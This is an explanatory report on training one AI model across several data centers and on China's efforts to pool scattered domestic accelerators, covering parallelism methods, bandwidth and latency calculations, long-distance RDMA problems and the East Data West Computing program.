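# Training AI models across several Chinese data centers to pool domestic accelerators

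## What is training across several data centers, and why would China want it?

Cross-site training means training one AI model on chips in two or more data centers at the same time. The chips are accelerators, processors built for the arithmetic of AI models. Nvidia, the American market leader, calls them GPUs, while Huawei, China's best-known supplier, calls them NPUs. Because the chips constantly exchange data during training, companies normally put them all at one site, meaning a single data center or a few neighboring buildings on one fast internal network. Running a finished model for users is much easier to spread out, because each request can go to whichever data center has room. *There's a catch with smaller AI data centers* (Lorica, 2026) describes this as already done in practice and treats training one large model across sites as the hard case.

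There is no sharp line between one site and several. Meta's Prometheus cluster in Ohio has hundreds of thousands of GPUs in several buildings and functions like a single machine, according to *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026), though Lorica puts the span of its network at more than 100 kilometers. The cloud company WhiteFibre sells two data centers 83 kilometers apart as one logical cluster (Lagonsin, 2026, *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster*). Chinese trials span distances from the width of a city to more than 2,000 kilometers.

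### One training step

A model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts in many small steps. Large models mostly train synchronously, meaning that every accelerator finishes a step before any starts the next. *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024) lists GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Grok among the models that trained this way.

A step begins with the forward pass, in which the accelerators run a batch of text through the model's layers in order and the model predicts each next word. The loss is a single number that measures the error in these predictions compared with the real text. The backward pass then goes through the layers in reverse and computes, for every parameter, how much the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly. These values form the gradient. Each group of accelerators has a different gradient because it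 worked on different text, so the groups average their gradients. Every group then adjusts its parameters slightly in the direction opposite to the average gradient, which keeps all copies of the model identical.

With N groups, a gradient gᵢ from each group and a step size η, the parameters θ change like this:

θ(new) = θ(old) − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N

Suppose a parameter is 0.50, and two sites compute gradients of 0.2 and 0.4 for it. The average gradient is 0.3, so with a step size of 0.1, both sites change the parameter to 0.47. Real training software also keeps running averages of past gradients, but the exchange between sites is the same. If both sites processed equal amounts of text, the result matches what one site would have got from the whole batch, apart from rounding. Distance therefore slows a synchronous run but does not affect the model's quality.

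The wait can be long because no group can update until the last gradient arrives. Patel and colleagues point out that a single chip running 10% slow makes the whole run 10% slower, and a slow link between sites slows the whole run too. Light in fiber takes 43 milliseconds to cross the United States and return, not counting equipment delays. Local-update training avoids most of this waiting by letting each site run many steps alone and merging the sites' models only occasionally, but it does not exactly match single-site training.

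### Four ways to divide the work

Large models do not fit on one accelerator. Training commonly takes 16 bytes of memory per parameter to hold the parameters, their gradients and the optimizer's records, so a model with 100 billion parameters needs 1.6 terabytes, several times the memory of any one accelerator. Engineers therefore divide the model as well as the text among accelerators. Each division of the model adds to the data that accelerators must exchange, which would otherwise be only the gradients they average.

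In data parallelism, each group of accelerators holds a full copy of the model and processes a share of the text. If a batch has 1,000 documents and there are two groups, each group processes 500. The groups exchange gradients once per step.

In pipeline parallelism, successive layers sit on different accelerators. One site might hold layers 1 to 30 of a 60-layer model and another layers 31 to 60. The output of layer 30 crosses the link between them in the forward pass, and the matching gradient comes back in the backward pass. If each batch were sent through whole, the second site would sit idle while the first computed, so engineers split the batch into smaller microbatches and send them through one after another, which lets both sites work at the same time.

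Tensor parallelism splits individual layers across accelerators. Most of the work in a layer is multiplication by large tables of numbers. Four accelerators can each hold a quarter of such a table and compute part of the result, but in every layer they have to combine the parts before the next operation can start.

Expert parallelism places the "experts" of a mixture-of-experts model on different accelerators. Experts are alternative blocks within a layer, and each word uses only a few of them. For example, if eight experts are on eight accelerators and the model routes a word to experts 2 and 7, the data for that word must travel to those two accelerators and back, and the next layer may use a different pair.

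Data and pipeline parallelism can work between distant data centers, but tensor and expert parallelism cannot. Nvidia builds its training software on this distinction. *AI大模型跨域训练池化调度技术体系白皮书* (周, 孙 et al., 2025), a white paper from Purple Mountain Laboratories, a network research institute in Nanjing, makes the same distinction. The difference is largely due to how often the chips must stop and wait. The usual form of tensor parallelism combines partial results four times per layer, twice in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass, or 280 times per microbatch in a 70-layer model. Nvidia measured a round trip of 21 milliseconds between data centers in Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 kilometers apart. If each one-way trip takes half that time, 280 exchanges would add almost three seconds of delay to every microbatch. Data parallelism averages gradients, which incurs the delay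 only a few times per training step, and software can overlap part of that delay with computation.

Cross-site runs therefore combine the methods, keeping tensor and expert traffic inside a server or a site and sending only data-parallel or pipeline traffic over the long link. In Nvidia's software, the accelerators first add up gradients within each site, then exchange the sums between sites, then distribute the result locally. Nvidia trained a model with 340 billion parameters on 3,072 GPUs, half in Chicago and half in Ashburn, at over 96% of the speed of the same number of GPUs at one site. 周 and colleagues instead sent pipeline traffic over more than 2,000 kilometers of fiber. They used a model with 101 billion parameters and only 24 of Nvidia's H20s, a GPU designed to fit within US export limits. The run reached 89% of single-site speed, and 94% once transfers overlapped with computation.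 Both tests used Nvidia hardware, so neither shows how well Huawei's accelerators would perform.

### Pooling chips and dispatching jobs

Pooling means using accelerators from several sites or owners for one job. Chinese announcements often do not clearly distinguish pooling from the simpler practice of sending each whole job to a site with spare capacity.

If two data centers each have 16 free accelerators, a scheduler that can only send a whole job to one site cannot place a job that needs 24. 周 and colleagues staged nearly this situation. They reduced the free capacity until no cluster had three idle eight-GPU servers, then submitted a 24-GPU job, which queued. When they allowed the scheduler to combine sites under different owners, it offered to split the job between a cluster in Qingyang, in the northwest, and one in Hangzhou, near the east coast. Before the start, the scheduler had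 to evict another job that had taken the Qingyang GPUs, also by design. Once training began, data crossed between the two clusters during every step, which is pooling in the strict sense.

The Chinese term for computing-power scheduling, 算力调度, covers much more than training across data centers. Among the self-described scheduling platforms, 周 and colleagues found cloud storefronts where customers pick a region themselves, tools for managing accounts at several clouds, and marketplaces that match buyers with sellers without scheduling any work. Others rent machines in bulk and dispatch tasks to them. The group uses a separate term, computing-network scheduling, only for its own goal, a system that automatically spreads one model over data centers with different owners, chips and locations. In August 2025, they knew of no precedent anywhere.

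A perfect dispatcher that assigned each job to a single site could keep every accelerator in China busy, but the largest possible training run would still be no bigger than the largest site allows. An operator that announces it has "connected" a dozen data centers has trained a model across them only if gradients or layer outputs passed between them during training. Sending a dataset to a distant site beforehand, or the finished model back afterwards, is ordinary file transfer.

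### Why American companies link sites

American companies link sites mainly because they cannot get enough electricity in one place. In 2024, Patel and colleagues listed power, permits and construction times as the limits. Shilov reported in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (2026) that power and cooling were pushing clusters of 100,000 or more accelerators beyond a single data center.

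Microsoft is a clear current example. Its Atlanta data center, which began operating in October 2025, has a dedicated fiber network to a sister site in Wisconsin, where the company had finished its first data center by June 2026, according to WisBusiness' *Microsoft brings online ‘world’s most powerful supercomputer’ in Mount Pleasant* (2026). Microsoft stacked the Atlanta racks on two floors to shorten the cables, so it probably would not split a job between states if it could avoid it. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* attributes the split to "land and power availability", and its *Infinite scale* (2025) also says that the largest training jobs are outgrowing the power and space of one facility. Both texts are announcements, and neither reports how fast a model trains across the two sites.

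Still, Microsoft starts from a strong position. It designed each of these sites for hundreds of thousands of recent Nvidia GPUs, runs them itself, and controls the fiber between them.

### Few, mixed and scattered

周 and colleagues also mention energy among the obstacles to putting 100,000 chips in one cluster. But they describe China's particular problem with advanced AI computing as chips that are few (少), mixed in type (杂) and scattered (散).

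The shortage is of advanced chips from Nvidia and similar companies. On October 17, 2023, the US Commerce Department tightened its export rules. In *广域长距离高性能传输技术研究与讨论*, 梁, 杨 and colleagues (2025) list the A100, A800, H100, H800, L40S and RTX 4090 among the Nvidia products affected. Nvidia had made the A800 and H800 for China to comply with an earlier rule, but the new rule restricted them too. The US has changed the limits more than once since then. 梁 and colleagues, who work at Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and the Harbin Institute of Technology, expected the ban to limit the computing power of any single Chinese cluster in the short term unless equivalent chips appeared. According to 周 and colleagues, competing sales channels then divided the scarce stock further.

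The mix of chips arises because Chinese designers are developing several kinds at once: general-purpose GPUs resembling Nvidia's, NPUs like Huawei's Ascend, and even more specialized circuits. 周 and colleagues add that the effort to keep pace with Nvidia leads to more and more models of each kind. Export controls probably contributed, since buyers who could no longer get Nvidia's best chips had reason to try several domestic ones, although the white paper does not argue this. The chips differ in speed, memory and software. In synchronous training, the fast chips wait for the slow ones unless engineers divide the work very carefully.

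China's accelerators are scattered largely because of government decisions. Many local governments classed AI computing as public infrastructure, and their building projects put accelerators in separate cities. National policy also spread data centers over eight hub regions, which are more than 1,000 kilometers apart according to 梁 and colleagues. The data centers also have different owners, which may be telecom operators, industrial parks or universities, each with its own job queue and priority rules. A central government plan of December 2023 called for ways to connect and schedule computing power across different owners, chip designs and places, and the white paper presents pooling as a response to that plan.

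周 and colleagues build pooling systems, so they have an interest in this diagnosis, and they give no chip counts to support it. It is still credible because the export rule is public, and 梁 and colleagues, writing about network transmission, also cite the embargo and the scattered clusters as China's reasons for joining distant sites.

It is much less clear whether pooling is the right remedy for the largest models. 梁 and colleagues write that wide-area training of large models is still disputed and that the network is the bottleneck. Even 周 and colleagues do not expect the builders of frontier models to want to combine different makes of chip across provinces. They write that such companies choose at most three sites, in the same city and with the same chips, and would rather move the servers closer together. They expect pooling to serve ordinary firms that adapt an existing model to their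 own data, which takes perhaps a few dozen chips for three days. Serving those firms would put idle accelerators to use but would not increase the size of the largest training run.

Pooling does not create more chips, and many of the chips it connects are already in use for other work. Connecting sites can also slow training. If two sites with 10,000 identical accelerators each run together at 90% of single-site speed, they do the work of 18,000 accelerators. If a site with 1,000 accelerators joins one with 10,000 at the same 90%, together they do the work of 9,900, which is less than the larger site could do alone. These limits affect how much pooling can add to the largest training run that China's own accelerators could support.

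## How much data must pass between sites, and how fast a link does that take?

The time accelerators wait for data from another site depends on the link's bandwidth (how much data it carries per second) and its delay (how long each bit takes to arrive). Operators can add bandwidth with more fiber or better equipment, but the delay can't fall below the time light takes to travel the distance.

### Data parallelism

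To average their gradients, sites usually use a method called ring all-reduce, which cuts the gradient into as many pieces as there are sites. In a first round, each site ends up with the sum of one piece. In a second round, the finished sums travel to all the others. A site sends all the pieces but one in each round, so with S sites and P parameters:

data each site sends per step = 2 × (S − 1)/S × P × bytes per number

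*Improving training time and GPU utilization in geo-distributed language model training* (Palak, Reddy and colleagues, 2024) calculates communication time from the same formula. The factor in front of P is 1 for two sites and 1.33 for three, and it approaches 2 as the number of sites grows.

With two sites and 16-bit gradients, which take two bytes per number, each site sends the other 200 gigabytes in every training step for a model with 100 billion parameters. That takes 0.5 seconds at 3.2 Tbit/s and 16 seconds at 100 Gbit/s. For a model with one trillion parameters, each site sends 2 terabytes, which takes 5 seconds at the faster speed and 160 seconds at the slower one. The number of accelerators doesn't change the amount sent, because the accelerators at each site add up their gradients before anything crosses the link.

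Whether half a second matters depends on how long the accelerators compute between exchanges. Training a dense model, meaning one without experts, takes about six operations per parameter for each token, a piece of text averaging three-quarters of an English word. *The Life of a Token* (2026), a tutorial on training traffic, puts the usual batch at roughly 1 to 10 million tokens per step. If the batch has 4.2 million tokens and the two sites have 10,000 accelerators in total, each sustaining 150 trillion operations per second, the 100-billion-parameter model needs about 1.7 seconds to compute each step. A link of about 1 Tbit/s would move the gradients in the same time, while a 100 Gbit/s link would take almost ten times as long.

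The trillion-parameter model needs ten times as much computing and sends ten times as much data, so it needs the same 1 Tbit/s. For dense models on two sites, P cancels out:

bandwidth at which transfer takes as long as computing ≈ 2.7 × C / T

Here C is the combined speed of all the accelerators in operations per second, T is the number of tokens in a batch, and the result is in bits per second. Doubling the number of accelerators doubles the bandwidth needed, and doubling the batch size halves it. Beyond some size, though, a larger batch adds little to how much the model improves per step. Mixture-of-experts models need more bandwidth than the formula gives, because each token uses only a few experts but the sites must exchange gradients for all of them.

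A terabit per second is still very little compared with the network inside a site. If a site has 5,000 accelerators, each with a 200 Gbit/s port, the ports total 1,000 Tbit/s. The ratio of that total to the link's capacity, called the oversubscription ratio, is 1,000 to 1.

### Pipeline parallelism

Between layers, a model represents each token as a list of numbers, and the length of that list is the model's hidden size. When the boundary between two sites falls between two layers, these lists cross the link:

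data per microbatch = sequence length × sequences per microbatch × hidden size × bytes per number

A dense model with 100 billion parameters could have 80 layers and a hidden size of 10,240. One sequence of 4,096 tokens then produces 84 megabytes of activations to send between sites, which takes 7 milliseconds over a 100 Gbit/s link. A batch of 4.2 million tokens contains 1,024 such sequences, so 86 gigabytes of activations cross the link in the forward pass, and the same amount of gradient data returns in the backward pass. The table compares this with data parallelism and includes a trillion-parameter model with 128 layers and a hidden size of 25,600.

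| Model and method | Data each way per step | At 100 Gbit/s | At 3.2 Tbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion parameters, data parallelism | 200 GB | 16 s | 0.5 s |
| 100 billion parameters, pipeline parallelism | 86 GB | 6.9 s | 0.2 s |
| 1 trillion parameters, data parallelism | 2,000 GB | 160 s | 5 s |
| 1 trillion parameters, pipeline parallelism | 215 GB | 17 s | 0.5 s |

Pipeline traffic grows with the number of tokens in the batch, and data-parallel traffic grows with the number of parameters. For two sites, the two are equal when the number of tokens in the batch equals the parameter count divided by the hidden size. *CrossPipe* (Chen, Kubicek and colleagues, 2025), a study from ETH Zürich, gives this quotient as 1.8 million for Mistral 7B, 25 million for Llama 3 405B and 96 million for DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model. So at ordinary batch sizes, pipeline parallelism sends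 much less data than data parallelism for the largest models but can send more for small ones.

Chen and colleagues also simulated training Llama 3 405B across two data centers. At 32 Gbit/s, pipeline parallelism was up to three times as fast as data parallelism, but the gap became negligible above roughly 8 Tbit/s. At 512 Gbit/s, pipeline parallelism still took 1.3 times as long as it would have at a single site. *Bandwidth-Aware and Cost-Efficient Pipeline Parallel Scheduling in Geo-Distributed LLM Training* (2026) cites an earlier comparison across cloud regions that also favored pipelines.

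The 2,000-kilometer test by Purple Mountain Laboratories offers a rough check on the pipeline formula. Zhou and colleagues trained an enlarged version of the Mixtral model with 15 microbatches per step, each containing two sequences of 16,384 tokens. If they kept Mixtral's hidden size of 4,096, about 4 gigabytes crossed each way per step. Limiting one link to 400 Mbit/s lengthened a step from 68 seconds to 185. At that speed, 4 gigabytes take 80 seconds to send in each direction, which is consistent with the slowdown of nearly two minutes. With data parallelism, the same model would have sent about 200 gigabytes each way, which would have taken over an hour per step on the 400 Mbit/s link.

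Pipeline parallelism has a disadvantage too, because it must send data across the link for every microbatch. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore recommends data parallelism where delay is the main problem and pipeline parallelism where bandwidth is scarce.

### Delay, and how to hide it

Light in fiber takes about 5 microseconds per kilometer, so a signal takes 10 milliseconds to travel 2,000 kilometers and 20 milliseconds to make the round trip, regardless of bandwidth. Real links are slower because cables rarely run straight and equipment adds time. Nvidia measured a 21-millisecond round trip between Chicago and Ashburn, about twice the time light takes to travel through 1,000 kilometers of fiber and back.

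The time for one transfer is the delay plus the amount of data divided by the bandwidth. At 100 Gbit/s, the 200-gigabyte gradient takes 16 seconds to send, so the 10-millisecond delay over 2,000 kilometers hardly matters. The 84-megabyte pipeline message takes 7 milliseconds to send, so the same delay more than doubles its transfer time. A pipeline that paused for a 20-millisecond round trip at each of 100 microbatches would lose two seconds per step.

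Software can avoid most of these pauses by overlapping communication with computation, so that accelerators keep working while the link carries data. In data parallelism, the backward pass finishes the gradients of the last layers first, and these can be sent while those of earlier layers are still being computed. Nvidia splits the transfer into chunks to allow this. In its test with the 340-billion-parameter model, utilization, the share of the GPUs' peak speed that training actually used, fell only from 51% at one site to 49% at two. But a layer's gradients are summed over all microbatches, so they are not ready to send until the last microbatch has gone back through that layer. Gradients can therefore be sent only near the end of a step, and overlapping the whole transfer with computation takes a faster link than the formula above suggests.

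Pipelines can spread their transfers over the whole step, but the order of work affects how long accelerators sit idle. In a common schedule, each accelerator first runs a few forward passes and then alternates between one forward pass and one backward pass. An accelerator at the first site cannot start a backward pass until the gradient for that microbatch returns from the second site. If the gradient is late, the accelerator sits idle, and because the order is fixed, similar gaps recur through the step. Running more forward passes in advance gives the accelerator work to do while it waits, but takes more memory, because it has to keep the intermediate results of every microbatch whose gradient has not yet returned.

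Chen and colleagues built software that measures computing time, delay and bandwidth and uses them to schedule the work. They tested it on 32 Nvidia GPUs in a Swiss supercomputer, adding artificial delays between two halves of the machine, with a model whose layers were as large as those of Llama 3 70B. With the same memory, their schedules shortened a step by up to 33.6%. When they doubled both the batch and the memory for intermediate results, a delay of 76 milliseconds per crossing, equal to about 15,000 kilometers of fiber, made the run only about 6% slower than with no delay. That case assumed plenty of bandwidth, equivalent to about 840 Gbit/s for 16 parallel pipelines. With a delay of just 9.5 milliseconds but only 105 Gbit/s, the run was 33% slower. For a large model at 2,000 kilometers, limited bandwidth is thus a much bigger problem than distance. However, the tests used Nvidia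 hardware and emulated links, and did not include packet loss.

*GeoPipe* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea of running ahead to Chinese accelerators. Their group at the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, with support from Huawei, spread 64 Ascend 910B chips over three sites joined by 120 kilometers of optical network with a total capacity of 3.2 Tbit/s. They trained models with 13 and 72 billion parameters at different bandwidth limits. Their schedule cut the idle share of computing time by up to 79% compared with the common schedule, but it shortened steps by only about 9%, so the accelerators cannot have been idle for much more than a tenth of the time under the common schedule. Both schedules ran on the same links, so the comparison does not measure cross-site efficiency, the speed relative to the same chips at one site. It also shows little about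 the effect of distance, since light covers 120 kilometers in 0.6 milliseconds.

A larger batch also helps because it reduces the share of each step that the pipeline spends partly idle, filling at the start and emptying at the end. When 周 and colleagues raised the batch from 30 to 128 sequences, their 2,000-kilometer run reached 98% of single-site speed.

### Why RDMA slows down over long links

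These transfer times hold only if the machines can use the link's full bandwidth, which they often cannot do over long distances. Training systems usually move data by remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which one machine's network card reads or writes another machine's memory without involving that machine's operating system. RoCE, the common version for Ethernet, was designed for data centers, where replies arrive within microseconds and the network almost never loses a packet.

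At 100 Gbit/s, a sender on a 2,000-kilometer link transmits 250 megabytes before the first acknowledgment can return. If its network card allows less unacknowledged data than that, the card stops sending and some of the link's capacity goes unused. *MatchRDMA* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two further problems. Data already in transit can overflow the buffers at the far end when traffic there slows down, and the congestion warning reaches the sender too late.

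Lost packets make matters worse. Classic RoCE cards use a rule known as go-back-N, under which the sender repeats the missing packet and everything it sent after it. Over a long link, "everything after it" can be a great deal. Prasanna (2026), in *When Does Distributed AI Inference Need More Wide-Area Bandwidth*, a paper from the network operator Lightstorm, estimates the effect as:

useful share of bandwidth ≈ 1 / (1 + p × W)

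In this formula, p is the fraction of packets lost and W is the number of packets in flight during one round trip. A 2,000-kilometer link running at 400 Gbit/s has about 111,000 large packets in flight. About 90% of its bandwidth remains useful if one packet in a million is lost, but less than half does if one in 100,000 is lost. The formula is a simple model that ignores timeouts, and Prasanna calls it generous.

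Ordinary long-distance networks lose packets at such rates. *Uno* (2025) reports losses of about 1 packet in 80,000 between one pair of North American cloud regions and 1 in 20,000 between another. *SDR-RDMA* (Khalilov, Shen and colleagues, 2025) measured a 100 Gbit/s connection through a public provider between two Swiss data centers about 350 kilometers apart. Loss ranged from 1 packet in 10,000 to more than 1 in 10, depending on packet size and the trial. According to the same paper, loss rates on private optical networks can be as low as 1 in 100 million.

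Packets that arrive in the wrong order have a similar effect. Shared networks often send packets along several routes to balance the load, and some overtake others. As 周 and colleagues explain, the receiving card finds a gap in the sequence numbers and requests packets again even though they are still on the way. The sender may also treat the gap as a sign of congestion and slow down.

### Reserved channels, gateways and control by segment

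One remedy is to reserve an optical channel from end to end, so that packets follow a single path and do not queue behind other customers' data. 梁 and colleagues prefer these all-optical lines to ordinary internet routing for this reason, although they cost more and are less flexible. Reserving capacity on a shared network also works. When 周 and colleagues added competing traffic to their 2,000-kilometer link, a training step took 171 seconds instead of 68. With capacity reserved for the training job, it took 70 seconds.

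A reserved line can still deliver far less than its rated speed, as a test between Shenzhen and Zhongwei, in the northwestern region of Ningxia, showed. Peng Cheng Laboratory and the operator China Unicom connected machines over 2,100 kilometers of all-optical line at 100 Gbit/s. They repeatedly transferred files of equal size, using Nvidia's ConnectX-5 network cards and a standard RDMA measuring tool. Liang and colleagues published a sample of 40 results for each type of operation. Writes to the distant machine ran at 37 to 98 Gbit/s, with a median of about 75. Reads ranged from 0.2 to 98 Gbit/s, with a median of 37, and seven of the 40 stayed below 1 Gbit/s.

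The best results show that the line itself could carry nearly its full rate. 梁 and colleagues could not determine what caused the poor ones because the cards' internal workings are closed, but they suspect that the cards' control methods suit only the short delays inside a data center. Such swings would severely slow synchronous training, since a 200-gigabyte gradient takes 16 seconds at 98 Gbit/s and more than two hours at 0.2 Gbit/s. The test shows only how unmodified network cards perform on such a line, because it involved no AI training or accelerators.

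In the design by 周 and colleagues, a gateway at the sending site checks each packet and acknowledges it immediately, so the card can keep sending without waiting for a reply from the distant site. The gateway keeps a copy of each packet until the far side confirms arrival. If the far side reports a packet missing or does not answer in time, the gateway resends only that packet, instead of the server having to do so.

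With early acknowledgments, the sender may flood the far end with data. Engineers therefore control congestion separately inside the sending data center, between the gateways and inside the receiving data center. Each segment reacts within its own delay, and the gateways exchange information about the rate the far side can accept. Dai and colleagues simulated their version, MatchRDMA, for two data centers up to 1,000 kilometers apart and found up to 20 times the throughput of conventional RDMA. Much of the gain comes from the early acknowledgments, since an older scheme that also used them coped with distance almost as well. The rate matching mainly reduced congestion and the amount of data piling up at the far end. Because the results are simulated, the figure of 20 is a poor guide to the gain on a real line.

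Khalilov and colleagues propose adding redundant data to each message, so the receiver can reconstruct missing packets without another round trip. This works best for messages that take little time to send compared with the delay. For a 128-megabyte message over 3,750 kilometers, they calculate that resending can make the transfer 3 to 10 times slower once more than 1 in 10,000 packets are lost. Pipeline messages are often about that size. For messages above roughly 32 gigabytes, resending only the missing packets is better, because redundant data takes up bandwidth and the sender has enough other data to send while it waits.

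Without RDMA, engineers can fall back on TCP, the ordinary internet protocol, but a single TCP connection slows down sharply with distance. Palak and colleagues measured 1,220 Mbit/s at a delay of 10 milliseconds and 293 Mbit/s at 40. PyTorch, the training software they tested, opened one connection between each pair of machines, and data-parallel steps at 40 milliseconds took more than 15 times as long as inside one data center. Opening many connections raised the speed to 5 Gbit/s per pair. Some of the worst results for cross-site training are therefore due more to software settings than to the fiber.

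### What links cost in China, and which limit comes first

Few prices for long-distance capacity in China are public. 梁 and colleagues write that a 100 Gbit/s line between provinces rents for several hundred thousand yuan a month. They also report, based on information from China Unicom, that a single port on the commercial backbone commonly runs at 100 Gbit/s. Faster links need several channels or newer equipment. Operators expand their networks before the existing capacity is full, so some is spare, but neither 梁 and colleagues nor the operators they consulted say how much is spare between particular cities. Palak and colleagues put most links between data centers outside China at a few hundred Gbit/s to a few Tbit/s.

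At an assumed 500,000 yuan a month per line, the ten lines needed for the 1 Tbit/s in the earlier example would cost 5 million yuan a month. Spread over 10,000 accelerators, that is 500 yuan each per month, probably a small part of what an accelerator costs to own and run. For a large run, the harder question is whether an operator can supply ten or more channels on the same route. Companies such as China Telecom own their fiber, so these rental prices do not apply to their trials.

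For small jobs, the first obstacle is the cost of a dedicated line. The 24-GPU run by 周 and colleagues sent about 4 gigabytes each way in a 68-second step, an average of about 0.5 Gbit/s. A dedicated 100 Gbit/s line would have been almost entirely unused and would have cost over 20,000 yuan per GPU each month. Operators also rent these lines by the month, while 周 and colleagues have three-day jobs in mind. Customers with such jobs would have to share a line, with enough capacity reserved to keep other traffic from slowing their training. 梁 and colleagues suggest that operators could lower the cost by letting customers take a channel on demand and release it after use.

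Bandwidth becomes the limit as the sites grow, especially with data parallelism. If the earlier example used 100,000 accelerators of the same speed and kept the same batch size, it would need nearly 10 Tbit/s. Engineers can reduce that by enlarging the batch, switching to a pipeline or exchanging data less often through local-update training. Delay becomes the limit before bandwidth only when the accelerators compute briefly between messages, as with small models or short microbatches. In the simulation of Llama 3 405B, each pipeline stage computed for about 109 milliseconds per forward pass, and raising the delay from 4 to 128 milliseconds had little effect on training speed.

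## What do China's state computing networks do, and what was tested on them?

In 2022, China's government began a national program to build data centers in selected regions and connect them. The national network currently shows officials where computing capacity is and how busy it is, while telecom operators and local platforms send jobs to sites with spare capacity. These functions are simpler than news reports abroad suggest when they describe parts of the program as one giant computer. Network researchers in Nanjing have trained single models over more than 2,000 kilometers of fiber, but the largest jobs in their published tests used only 32 accelerators.

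### East Data West Computing

East Data West Computing (东数西算) is a program to send data from China's crowded eastern cities to be processed in other parts of the country, mainly the west. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) dates its launch to February 17, 2022, and compares it with earlier state projects that moved water, electricity and gas between regions. Most customers are in the east, where land and power are scarce. The west has plenty of renewable energy, and its lower temperatures make cooling cheaper.

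The program has eight hub regions, which contain ten designated clusters of data centers. (Here a cluster is a whole district of data centers, not a group of accelerators on one network.)

| Hub region | Data center clusters |
|---|---|
| Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei | Zhangjiakou |
| Yangtze River Delta | Yangtze River Delta, Wuhu |
| Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macao | Shaoguan |
| Chengdu-Chongqing | Tianfu, Chongqing |
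| Inner Mongolia | Horinger |
| Guizhou | Gui'an |
| Gansu | Qingyang |
| Ningxia | Zhongwei |

梁 and colleagues put the distance between hubs at more than 1,000 kilometers. That fits long routes such as the one from Zhangjiakou in the north to Shaoguan in the south, which are about 1,800 kilometers apart in a straight line. But Qingyang and Zhongwei are only about 300 kilometers apart. The fiber routes are longer than the straight-line distances. For example, according to Hanso, data from Qingyang goes west to Lanzhou and then southeast to Xi'an before it continues east.

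With its 2021 plan for the hubs, the government wanted to place data centers sensibly, balance supply with demand, save energy and improve connections. The program was not originally meant for training AI models. Wang Jiandong, an official at the State Information Center, a government research institute, told China Securities Journal (2022) that one starting point was to fill empty data centers in central and western China.

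The networks' data centers were hard to fill. Hanso cites a Beijing industry association that found only 34–41% of rack space in use in the Gui'an, Qingyang and Zhongwei clusters. Many western data centers mostly stored data instead of processing it, partly because connections were expensive. A 1 Gbit/s private line rented for about 160,000 yuan a month and could account for 75% of the cost of a computing task. That is about 30 times the price per gigabit assumed earlier for a 100 Gbit/s line, so customers who need little capacity seem to pay far more per gigabit.

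Demand has grown since then. People's Daily's *How is China Building a National Integrated Computing Power Network?* (June 2026) described server halls running at full capacity at China Mobile's data center in Qingyang. The area had more than 110,000 PFLOPS of computing capacity at the end of 2025 and was expected to pass 200,000 by the end of 2026. One PFLOPS is a thousand trillion operations per second. The half-empty racks of 2025 are therefore a poor guide to how many accelerators are idle now, and the empty space may never have held any.

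### What the national network does today

Five government bodies issued the December 2023 plan mentioned earlier to speed up work on a national computing network, as Xinhua reported in *China accelerates building of national computing power network* (2023). Besides the fiber between the hubs, the network would include a national system of dispatch platforms linking those of regions, provinces and cities. The National Data Administration, which coordinates the work, described this system in an interview published in January 2024.

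South China Morning Post's *China aims to bring mega computing network online by next year* described the plan as bringing the hubs together into a pool of computing power. People's Daily explains more plainly that the network carries data and computing tasks to places that have the capacity to process them. It can do this without splitting a task between sites.

The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, calls for China to establish the nationwide computing network and continue East Data West Computing. In May 2026, the data administration again promised faster construction in its digital economy work plan for the year, according to *China to speed up development of nationwide computing network* (Cheng, 2026). Liu Liehong, who heads the agency, said in April that the emphasis was shifting from adding capacity to using it efficiently. He also listed nationwide monitoring and dispatch among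 the priorities (CGTN, 2026).

Monitoring is the most advanced function. Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen runs a test platform that shows where the country's AI computing capacity is and how heavily it is used. In June 2026, the platform covered 1.37 million PFLOPS in all ten clusters and some places outside the hubs. This was about 72% of the national total, which CGTN put at 1.88 million PFLOPS at 16-bit precision at the end of March. More than 80% of national capacity was in the eight hubs. In August, Science and Technology Daily's *Progress in Integrated Computing Network Construction* (2026) still gave the platform's share as about 70%.

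The 1.37 million PFLOPS figure is the total for many data centers with different chips and owners. Monitoring a data center does not give the platform the right to start jobs there. Deng Qing, a director at the laboratory, told People's Daily that monitoring has to come before efficient scheduling.

National matching and dispatch are at an earlier stage. In June, the data administration still spoke of speeding up its platform's practical deployment and matching supply with demand more precisely. Zhang Huawei, who manages China Mobile's scheduling platform, listed basic open questions, including whether the country needs a single scheduling authority and how participants should share the income.

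Dispatch already works on a smaller scale in Hubei province, where China Mobile's branch has 27 city-level data centers and 42 computing nodes, some still under construction. Its platform offers customers such as AI startups spare capacity from these sites and from other owners. In one example, a hospital uploads CT scans and receives a preliminary assessment in less than ten seconds. Such a request needs a nearby data center, but not several working together.

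Officials also give training a much lower network priority than the engineers who try to split it across sites do. Zhang Xianghong, who leads a national working group on data infrastructure standards, compared remote surgery to an ambulance in the emergency lane, while training a large model can wait in line and use capacity with looser limits on delay. That is true if the whole job runs at one site, because nobody needs an answer within milliseconds. But training one model across two sites is among the most demanding jobs the network could carry.

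### Is training across hubs an official goal?

The main official plans set goals for connecting and dispatching computing capacity, but not for training one model across hubs. The government's computing interconnection action plan calls for scheduling across owners, chip designs and regions by 2026, and for standard connections between most of the country's public computing resources by 2028. Under a related plan for interconnection nodes, one national node and a number of regional and industry nodes will register capacity, trade it and dispatch tasks.

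Local targets follow the same pattern. Chongqing's hub plan (2026) aims for 100,000 PFLOPS available for dispatch by 2027. The city also supports a cluster of at least 10,000 accelerators in Xinjiang, more than 2,000 kilometers away, as a low-cost "token factory", which suggests the cluster will run finished models for customers rather than train new ones.

An official list of research tasks, *算力强基揭榜行动任务榜单*, includes building a system that schedules work across regions and different types of chips. This could include splitting a training job between regions, but it could also mean sending each job to a suitable place. A separate task is to build a platform by 2026 that can train trillion-parameter models stably on 10,000 accelerators for at least 30 days, with at least 95% of that time spent on useful training. The target doesn't mention spreading the accelerators over several sites.

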